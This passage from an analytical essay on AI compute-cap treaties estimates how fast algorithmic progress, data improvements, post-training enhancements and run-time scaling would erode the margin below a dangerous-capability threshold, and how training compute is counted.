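However, the experiments may understate scale dependence. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this design as a fixed twofold saving. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold saving for runs of 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving for runs of 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the saving grows with compute.

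The curves fit closely over the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so the experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they give little support for any particular yearly rate of progress at the size of run that a treaty would cap.

### What scale dependence does to the danger point

If researchers stopped inventing anything today but companies kept enlarging their training runs, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing, so measurements against the LSTM would show a gain every year. The danger point wouldn't move, because its definition assumes today's methods, which already include the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would show progress of 63% a year against the LSTM. Against an ordinary transformer, under their assumptions, the same series would show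 a single twofold gain that didn't grow with scale.

Part of the historical efficiency gain may therefore never have lowered the danger point, even without a cap. Forethought uses the first version of the paper to estimate how large that part is. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when measured on training runs that grew over the period, but only 155-fold when measured on runs held at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 13 months instead of every 7, so the margin lasts about twice as long. Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than a threefold yearly efficiency gain suggests.

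This correction applies most clearly to the estimate of g = 2.7 from Ho and colleagues, who studied 2012 to 2023, when developers both abandoned the LSTM and greatly enlarged their training runs. Most of the estimates of 10 or more come from models released since 2023, nearly all of them transformers. Scher's lines also track the falling compute needed to reach a fixed capability, so growth in the size of runs can't have inflated them in the same way. A rate of 10 or 20 therefore probably doesn't need to be halved for scale dependence.

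Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, makes a similar point about the figures that AI companies calculate for themselves. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed stock of chips, which raises the same problem as a cap. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain.

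To remove the effect of growth, the company would have to train a model with its 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant scale is a factor of 2.5 in one year. A tenfold gain would then take 2.5 years instead of 1.9. The correction is modest because runs grow only threefold between the two measurements, whereas a comparison with the LSTM covers many years of growth. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

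Scale dependence can also make a cap less safe. Suppose a treaty had capped training runs at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP before anyone invented the transformer, and the danger point for LSTMs was 100 times higher, a margin of two orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that a transformer trained at the cap would match an LSTM trained with about 350 times as much compute, so the cap would have failed as soon as somebody trained such a transformer.

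A panel that had tested the new design at 10^15 FLOP would have seen a gain of at most 7.9-fold and expected half the margin to remain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer, the earlier example of a sudden jump, could likewise be far too low for large runs. A panel would need to test each important new method at several sizes to see whether the gain grows with size.

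However, a method that helps only in runs larger than the cap can't make the cap fail, because a developer who obeys the limit gets no benefit from the method.

### Better data

A cap would probably do less to slow improvements in training data. In the small-model experiment described earlier, better data gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better model design gave 3.7-fold. The newest training recipe and dataset used together gave about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. That is 1.57-fold a year, or a tenfold gain in about five years. Because all the runs compared were small, this rate gives some indication of how fast efficiency improves when runs can't grow, but the experiment covered only public methods and data and tested the models on fairly easy questions.

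*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gets a similar result from a single case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
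|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |

Only better data and better learning algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or a factor of 1.7 a year. This breakdown is a guess by someone who says they have no expertise in training language models, but the total 600-fold fall in cost is based on published figures, and it puts an upper bound on how fast the FLOP requirement for this one ability fell.

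Both cases concern models at about the level of GPT-2, so they don't show effects that appear only at larger scale. This limitation matters less for data than for model design, because some data improvements seem to help small runs most. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but stopped being worthwhile with enough compute. If that holds generally, a cap would keep developers in the range where careful data selection helps most.

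Work on data also needs few large training runs. A company can pay experts to write examples, or use a strong existing model to produce them, and neither counts towards the compute of the run that trains on those examples. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most past progress came from data. If that is right, a cap on training would leave the main source of progress largely untouched.

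That source of progress could run out for other reasons. Most public datasets are selections from the same copy of the web, and selection can only improve so much. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, through reinforcement learning, new model designs and a new training procedure. Even in these recent gains, the effects of algorithms and data are hard to separate, since reinforcement learning started to work partly because better data had made models good enough to succeed at some of the tasks they practised.

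### How much compute research needs

If researchers need very large runs to discover better methods, a cap will slow them down whatever those methods improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for all the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took hardly any operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

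Barnett then estimated that restricting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. This limit is much tighter than any of the proposed caps, because GPT-2's training compute is less than a hundredth of 10^24 FLOP. Barnett also applies the limit to all the experiments behind an innovation, whereas the proposals limit each run separately. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

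Barnett's method could err in either direction. Papers report successful experiments, so his totals leave out failures and much of the later testing at larger scale. He also could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, and Barnett thinks they might turn to methods that suit small runs. A cap could then speed up the kind of progress that makes it less effective.

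Counting innovations also gives a small tweak the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two scale-dependent changes. The first, the transformer, was well within Barnett's limits. The second, the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data, was harder to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that it took a series of very large runs to reveal the mistake.

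In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the 2022 case is typical of important discoveries. From a literature review, his team attributed about 99% of the historical efficiency gain to advances that show their value only with a lot of compute. In the team's own experiments on a model with 165 million parameters, three innovations that don't need scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain.

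In response to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that these experiments barely test the claim. They included only one method that the team classed as dependent on compute. That method is meant to make models more efficient to run, but the team didn't measure that efficiency. The other results only confirm that some innovations work at small scale.

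Better support comes from Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that many innovations look good in small runs but not in large ones. A company therefore needs some large runs to find out which of its ideas are worth keeping. Under a cap, though, it would only need to know which ideas work at the cap, and it could test that directly. The chips that did Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could do 500 runs of 10^24 FLOP in the same time. Unless the treaty also limits the total number of chips, a cap might give researchers more compute for experiments than they have now.

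Josephson doesn't expect hardware limits to stop progress. DeepSeek, which US export controls had cut off from the best chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 31 million chip-hours on more powerful chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

### When compute for experiments stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion for anyone relying on a cap. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their argument has three steps:

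1. Time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods.
2. A improves at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, E, and on how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.
3. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, A settles into growing at a rate proportional to it.

In symbols, the second step is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

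where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. After some time,

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Both time horizon and compute have grown at steady rates since 2019. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of compute, capability must grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizon.

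Whitfill and colleagues tested the model's prediction that, within a family of AI models made by the same methods, a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens time horizon by about the same percentage each time. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families fit this prediction reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical models also make this prediction. The test does not address the second step, which matters most for a cap. They assume that experimental compute is the only input to research, partly to simplify the mathematics.

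They also sketch a version in which researchers matter too. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If experimental compute stopped growing altogether, staff growth alone would keep g at about 1.35, given labour's weight in the model. A tenfold gain would then take almost eight years, provided AI systems didn't take over the research.

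To get that result, a treaty would have to freeze the compute used for experiments, which a cap on single runs doesn't do. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a company's research compute, so preventing the largest runs wouldn't affect the other nine tenths.

Their model and Barnett's catalogue conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett shows that many past discoveries needed little compute, while the model concerns how fast compute must grow to keep discoveries coming. He also finds that the compute behind a typical innovation has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for innovations that need substantial compute will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks limits at that level may slow progress. But it isn't clear that the trend reflects need, since researchers with bigger clusters may simply run bigger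 experiments.

### The life of a two-order margin

The next table shows how long a margin of two orders of magnitude would last if the cap left the rate of progress unchanged, halved it, or coincided with a fall to the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues. Halving the rate means that the danger point falls by half as many orders of magnitude a year, so a rate of 10-fold a year becomes 3.2-fold.

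| Rate before the cap (g) | Unchanged | Halved | 2.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 6.2 years |
| 20 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |

Someone who expects a cap to leave the rate of progress unchanged has to believe that progress comes mostly from data, or from experiments that fit under the cap. Barnett's catalogue supports this, at least for the next few years. Davidson's argument supports only part of it. He shows why recent measurements may be nearly right even at constant scale, but the margin would shrink at the measured rate only if researchers kept making discoveries as fast as before.

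There are two ways to defend the middle column. The first is to argue that half the starting rate came from measuring growing runs against an old design, which is plausible for a rate of 3 but much less so for 10 or 20. The second is to rely on Whitfill and colleagues, but then the parties would have to halve the growth of compute for experiments as well as cap individual runs.

The last column is the least certain, because it assumes that the extrapolation holds over five orders of magnitude and that neither better data nor post-training adds much to the rate. The 2.1 figure is also an average over years in which training runs were growing, and it includes the invention of the transformer, so it doesn't measure progress under a cap. If nobody invents anything comparable, progress at a fixed scale should be slower than 2.1 and the margin would last longer than six years, but another invention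 of that size could use up the margin at once.

Any slowdown would also be delayed. Companies would enter the agreement with methods they had developed but not yet used. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the rate of progress also adjusts gradually when compute growth changes. If g stayed at 10 for the first year and only then halved, the margin would last three years instead of four.

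## Gains made after pretraining

Most algorithmic progress takes effect only when somebody trains a new model, and inspectors can at least count the FLOP in that run. Improvements made after pretraining can also be applied to existing models. Suppose a company lawfully trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later somebody finds a technique that makes it perform like a model trained with 10^26. The company hasn't broken the cap, but anyone with a copy of the model can now have a system the parties meant to forbid.

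### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such improvements post-training enhancements. They measure each one by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure how well a model trained with C FLOP does on a test without the enhancement.
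2. Measure how well it does with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a developer would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

An enhancement worth a given factor of training compute reduces the margin by the base-10 logarithm of that factor. In the earlier example, the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the danger point is 10^27, so the margin is two orders of magnitude. With an enhancement worth a factor of 10, a run of 10^26 FLOP matches a run of 10^27 without it. The danger point therefore falls to 10^26, and the margin shrinks to one order of magnitude. At g = 3, the time the cap has left immediately drops from 4.2 years to 2.1.

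The gain can depend on the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, usually helps large models more than small ones, so a panel that measured its gain on small models would underestimate the margin lost. The panel needs to know how much less compute a developer would need to reach the dangerous capability, and this requires measurements on models as close to the danger point as is safe.

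### Large gains at low cost

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for fourteen enhancements of five kinds. The table gives one example of each kind. Most of the gains are lower bounds, because the enhanced model beat the largest model available for comparison.

| Enhancement | Gain | Orders of magnitude | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
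|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other programs | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 1.3 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: chain of thought | Over 9 on several tests | 1.0 | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding: a program that has the model try, test and revise its solutions | Over 10 on programming | 1.0 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers: a second model picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on maths problems | 1.4 | 0.05% | 200 times |
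| Better data: further training on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on the hardest maths | 0.7 to 1.8 | 10% | Unchanged |

The fourth row shows how they got such numbers. OpenAI had trained a copy of GPT-3 to judge whether a proposed solution to a maths problem was correct. A version with 6 billion parameters that answered with the best of 100 attempts beat a version with 175 billion parameters that made one attempt. The larger version had taken 26 times as much compute to train.

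Most of the enhancements made after pretraining were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining, so an actor who could not afford to train a frontier model could still improve one.

Individual figures deserve little trust. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and inventors tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. The gain from chain of thought looks large partly because the large comparison model was trained on too little text for its size, and newer models gave much smaller gains. The highest figure, 3,900 for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is what the training optimised. The same training gave no gain on many other tests. Developers have built most of these techniques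 into their models since 2023, so the survey is best read as a record of how large past gains were.

### Reasoning models

The largest recent jump came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. Across other tests and pairs of models, the multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

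The extra training probably added less than 20% (under 0.1 orders of magnitude) to the compute, for a gain of about one order of magnitude. This gain hardly shows up in pretraining loss, so models with equal loss can have very different scores.

Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of thinking for longer, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can switch extended thinking on or off, and the model wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with it on. The two effects were about equal, so each would account for a factor of about three in a tenfold gain.

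About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Breaking into a computer system is also easy to check, because the attempt either succeeds or fails. A panel worried about cyberattacks should therefore expect gains closer to those in programming than to the average across all tests.

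Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much this improves performance. Letting a model think for 100 times as long typically raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same rise. Ord also cites two estimates that 1,000 times as much run-time compute is worth about 100 times as much training compute. On these figures, ten times as much run-time compute removes about two thirds of an order of magnitude from the margin, and ten times as much reinforcement learning removes about one third.

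Reinforcement learning improved models for little extra compute as long as developers did little of it. In Ord's illustration, it rises from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3, which adds only 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI indicated it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer at the cap would have to cut pretraining to fit that increase and would lose more than it gained. So a cap that counts reinforcement learning limits this source of progress in new models, if the returns are as poor as Ord thinks.

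The returns may be higher than Ord estimated. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that his estimate rests on a few data points from charts whose scales OpenAI had mostly removed. It gives more weight to the likelihood that better algorithms have raised the returns since then, and cites a study in which an improved learning algorithm gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as a standard one. If the same were true of frontier models, a tenfold increase would use up about two thirds of an order of magnitude of margin instead of one third.

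### Whether gains multiply

Two enhancements that are each worth a factor of 10 could together be worth a factor of 100, which would use up a margin of two orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much lower than the product, but they found few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together.

AlphaCode, a programming system, is one of the few useful cases. Its developers added six enhancements one after another, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of them slightly lowered it. Together, the six were worth about a 6-fold increase in training compute, or 0.8 orders of magnitude. In another case, the model trained on cleaned science papers also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. By a rough estimate, this raised the gain from 5-fold to 6-fold on school maths, but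 from 67-fold to 2,400-fold on university science problems.

The gains from reinforcement learning and from repeated attempts seem to overlap a good deal. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. This substantially raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on the first try. For all but the smallest models, it hardly changed the share they solved at least once in 16 tries. Somebody who can easily check 16 answers therefore already has much of what reinforcement learning would provide. The overlap isn't complete, because on hard puzzles the training also led models to make correct moves that they had almost never made before.

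Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to use much longer chains of thought. If so, a panel that measured the whole gain from a reasoning model and then subtracted a further amount for the same long reasoning would count part of the gain twice.

Developers can also design a model with later enhancement in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that developers who plan to draw many answers from a model should train a smaller one on much more text than the usual rule recommends. A developer under a cap could get more from the permitted FLOP this way than tests on today's models would suggest. The smaller model would also take less compute to run.

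Nobody has a reliable rule for combining gains, so the panel would have to test the combinations directly. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best available enhancements and treating the result as a lower bound. If the panel estimates the danger point this way, D already accounts for every known enhancement, and the margin has to cover only those not yet found.

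### A fixed reserve for jumps

Steady progress uses up the margin gradually, so the parties can size the margin by how many years it must last. A new kind of enhancement reduces it all at once, even just after a review. Suppose the parties review the cap every year and leave a margin of 0.48 orders of magnitude, which at g = 3 is just enough to last until the next review. One month later, somebody publishes an enhancement worth a factor of 10. A developer could then build the dangerous system with little more than a quarter of the permitted compute, 11 months before the next review.

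More frequent reviews wouldn't solve this. The margin needs a fixed reserve on top of the allowance for steady progress, and the parties have to lower the cap after each jump to restore it. Reasoning models are the best guide to how large the reserve should be. Epoch AI's central estimate, a factor of 10, implies a reserve of one order of magnitude, and the top of its range implies two. One order of magnitude seems the least that a careful panel could accept for a cap reviewed yearly. If the cap has to stand for several years, a second jump becomes more likely, and two orders of magnitude would be safer.

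A jump can also raise the rate of progress that follows it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. These lines include the effect of growing training compute, so log10(g) did not necessarily double or triple. But if a new enhancement had just used up a panel's reserve, the panel would also have reason to raise its estimate of g.

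As with the transformer, adding the jump separately would count it twice if the measured rate already includes it. MIRI's catch-up rates cover the two and a half years in which reasoning models appeared. Suppose those models contributed one order of magnitude over that time, or 0.4 a year. MIRI's median rate is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, so the remaining 0.81 would be steady progress, or g = 6.5. The table compares the margins from the two ways of treating the jump.

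| Time the cap must last | Jump averaged into the rate (g = 16, no reserve) | Jump treated separately (g = 6.5, reserve of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 years | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Averaging is most dangerous for short periods, because it allows for less than half of a jump that could come all at once. Over five years it allows for two jumps, while the separate reserve allows for one. Using both the high rate and the full reserve would be cautious, but it would make the cap ten times lower than in the middle column.

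### Models already above the cap

Setting the cap below the danger point protects against new models, but a treaty may also let people keep using older models that took more compute than the cap allows. In the earlier example of such a treaty, the cap is 10^25 FLOP, the best existing model took 10^27, and the danger point is 10^28. The cap is three orders of magnitude below the danger point, but the existing model is only one below. An enhancement equivalent to 10 times more training compute would make the existing model dangerous, while new models trained at the cap would still be two orders of magnitude below the danger point. Lowering the cap further would not prevent this, because the existing model has already been trained.

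Shen and colleagues found that the longer they pretrained a chess model, the faster it improved under reinforcement learning, and they found the same pattern in a language model trained on mathematics. This adds to the worry, because the largest old models may also gain the most from new post-training.

To limit gains made after pretraining, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement. It counts any further training of such a model as post-training, whatever the method. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the treaty's general cap of 10^24 FLOP, and people had already downloaded many of them. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't stop people from using the downloaded models but can prevent large modifications to them.

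A limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would still have allowed almost every enhancement that Davidson and colleagues examined in their 2023 survey. The clearest exception is the largest model trained on cleaned science papers, which took roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training. By the usual rule for training compute, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on another 240 billion tokens, about an eighth of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 2.

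If pretraining took 10^25 FLOP and Ord's illustrative shares are right, o1 needed about 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning and o3 about 10^24. The limit would then barely allow developers to turn an old model into something like o1, a gain worth about one order of magnitude, and would forbid turning it into something like o3. Better learning algorithms would get more out of the same 10^23 FLOP. Models that have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning would gain less, since another 10^23 FLOP would add little.

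The draft's list of approved methods also helps. It binds every run above 10^22 FLOP, so a newly invented form of post-training would have to use no more than that. But the limit applies to each run separately, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody evaded it by splitting a model's training across several runs.

### What a limit on training leaves out

The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Writing a better prompt, connecting the model to a search engine, putting it in a scaffold or letting it run for a week changes no parameters, so none of these counts towards any limit. In the 2023 survey, prompting and scaffolding each improved results on some tests by as much as about one order of magnitude more training compute would have. The draft restricts research into better algorithms for running models as well as for training them, but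 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation that made much better use of run-time or fine-tuning compute would put the agreement at serious risk.

Longer reasoning can use up less of the margin if its benefits level off. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used, and finds diminishing returns and then a plateau. If dangerous abilities also plateaued, a panel could test a model at the plateau and learn how dangerous longer reasoning could make it.

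Tests of cyberattacks are less reassuring. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attack a simulated corporate network, which took 32 steps to break into, and a simulated industrial control system, which took seven. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in run-time compute raised performance by a similar amount, with no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model. In a separate AISI set of narrower cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens.

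The two findings partly agree, because equal gains from each tenfold increase in tokens mean diminishing returns per token. They differ on the plateau, perhaps because of differences in model strength. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that weaker models stalled in AISI's tests while the strongest were still improving at 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* likewise reports that newer models benefit more from large budgets. A panel that used a small budget to save money would therefore underestimate the newest models most.

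Barnett replies in defense of limits on training that if dangerous results require a great deal of run-time compute, people may be able to get them only on large clusters, which inspectors already monitor. The argument is sound for work that needs many copies of a model running for months, as automating AI research might. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly predicts that systems that need heavy run-time compute would run in fewer copies, and that controlling that compute would matter more than possessing the model.

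The reply is much weaker for a single attack. Crosley reports that, by AISI's figures, a run of 100 million tokens against its simulated targets cost about $85 with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. These targets had no defenders, so the same budget might achieve much less against a real company. But each run takes little computing. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP for the whole run. The 16 H100 chips that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could do enough arithmetic for 35,000 such runs in a year. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real number would be lower, but even 3,500 runs a year would be plenty for a criminal.

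Monitoring a large cluster also helps only if inspectors may restrict what they find there. Under the draft treaty, people may run existing models freely, and the inspectors' main task is to distinguish this from training. One suggested method is connecting the chips with slow cables, which makes training impractical but still lets each model reason for as long as its owner likes. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much harder to verify that nobody is using an existing model dangerously than to verify that nobody is training a new one. They don't restrict use because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not yet capable enough for it to matter much.

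Where a dangerous task does need a large cluster, that protection may not last. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On one set of difficult maths problems, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to reach a score that a newer one reached with 5 million in December. Suppose a dangerous task at first needs 100 times the computing power of the largest unmonitored cluster. At those rates, that cluster could run it in two to three years. It could take somewhat longer, because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, and the treaty limits a cluster's speed regardless of its price.

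## Errors in counting training compute

An inspector checking a run against a cap needs to know how many FLOP it used, and any count can be wrong. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP, and a developer honestly reports that figure for a run that used 1.3 × 10^24. The run is then 0.11 orders of magnitude closer to the danger point than the parties intended, and the margin has to cover the difference.

There is also no agreed standard for which operations to include, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts cumulative training compute.

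### One run counted two ways

The first method starts from the model's architecture and multiplies the operations needed for each token by the number of tokens, as the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token does. The second starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

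For the largest version of Llama 2, the architecture method gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta reported that the run used about 1.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the AI Act, use a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for this chip. At peak speed, the chips could have done 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.

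| Assumed utilisation | Hardware count (FLOP) | Compared with the architecture count |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5 × 10^23 | 34% lower |
| 40% | 7.3 × 10^23 | 13% lower |
| 50% | 9.2 × 10^23 | 9% higher |

The two methods agree if utilisation was about 46%. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and guessed a utilisation within the usual range would have been off by at most a third.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, accepts both methods in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute but calls the first more precise. It describes the second as chip-days multiplied by peak speed and doesn't mention utilisation. Taken literally, that formula would overstate a typical run's compute two- to threefold.

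One of the Commission's own examples of a hardware count is probably wrong by a factor of three or more. For a language model with about a billion parameters and 370,000 hours on H100 chips, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the usual rule, a model of that size would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. Either the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the hours include other work. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest checking a declared figure by comparing the hardware count with a count based on parameters and tokens, which would have revealed the discrepancy here.

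### What the 730 days assume

MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP comes from a hardware count worked backwards. The assumptions are in the notes to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues: 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise, it can do twice as many, or 1.98 × 10^15. The speed of the cluster and the time it needs are therefore

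16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

With 16-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would need four years.

| | 50% utilisation | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4.0 years | 5.0 years | 6.7 years |

Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". Optimistic assumptions about the chips are the cautious choice, because inspectors need to know how soon an unmonitored cluster could reach the cap.

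The same assumptions would be unsafe in an estimate of the danger point. Suppose a dangerous model took a known number of chip-hours, and a panel assumed 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation when the developer had used 16-bit arithmetic at 30%. The panel would put the danger point 3.3 times too high. At g = 10, the cap would fail about six months earlier than the panel expected. A panel that has to guess should assume fast chips when estimating what a hidden cluster could do, and slow chips when estimating how much compute a dangerous model took.

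### What counts as training

**Precision.** The Frontier Model Forum and the Commission both count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The Forum does this because it considers capability to depend mainly on the number of operations. Scher and colleagues use the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. For 8-bit training, all three rules give the same total, while a rule that weighted operations by their length in bits would give half as much. Outsiders often don't know which number format a developer used, which is a bigger problem. In one case described by Epoch AI, this uncertainty could change the estimate fourfold.

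When Epoch AI estimates the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model, it counts only the parameters used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. An outsider who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute about tenfold.

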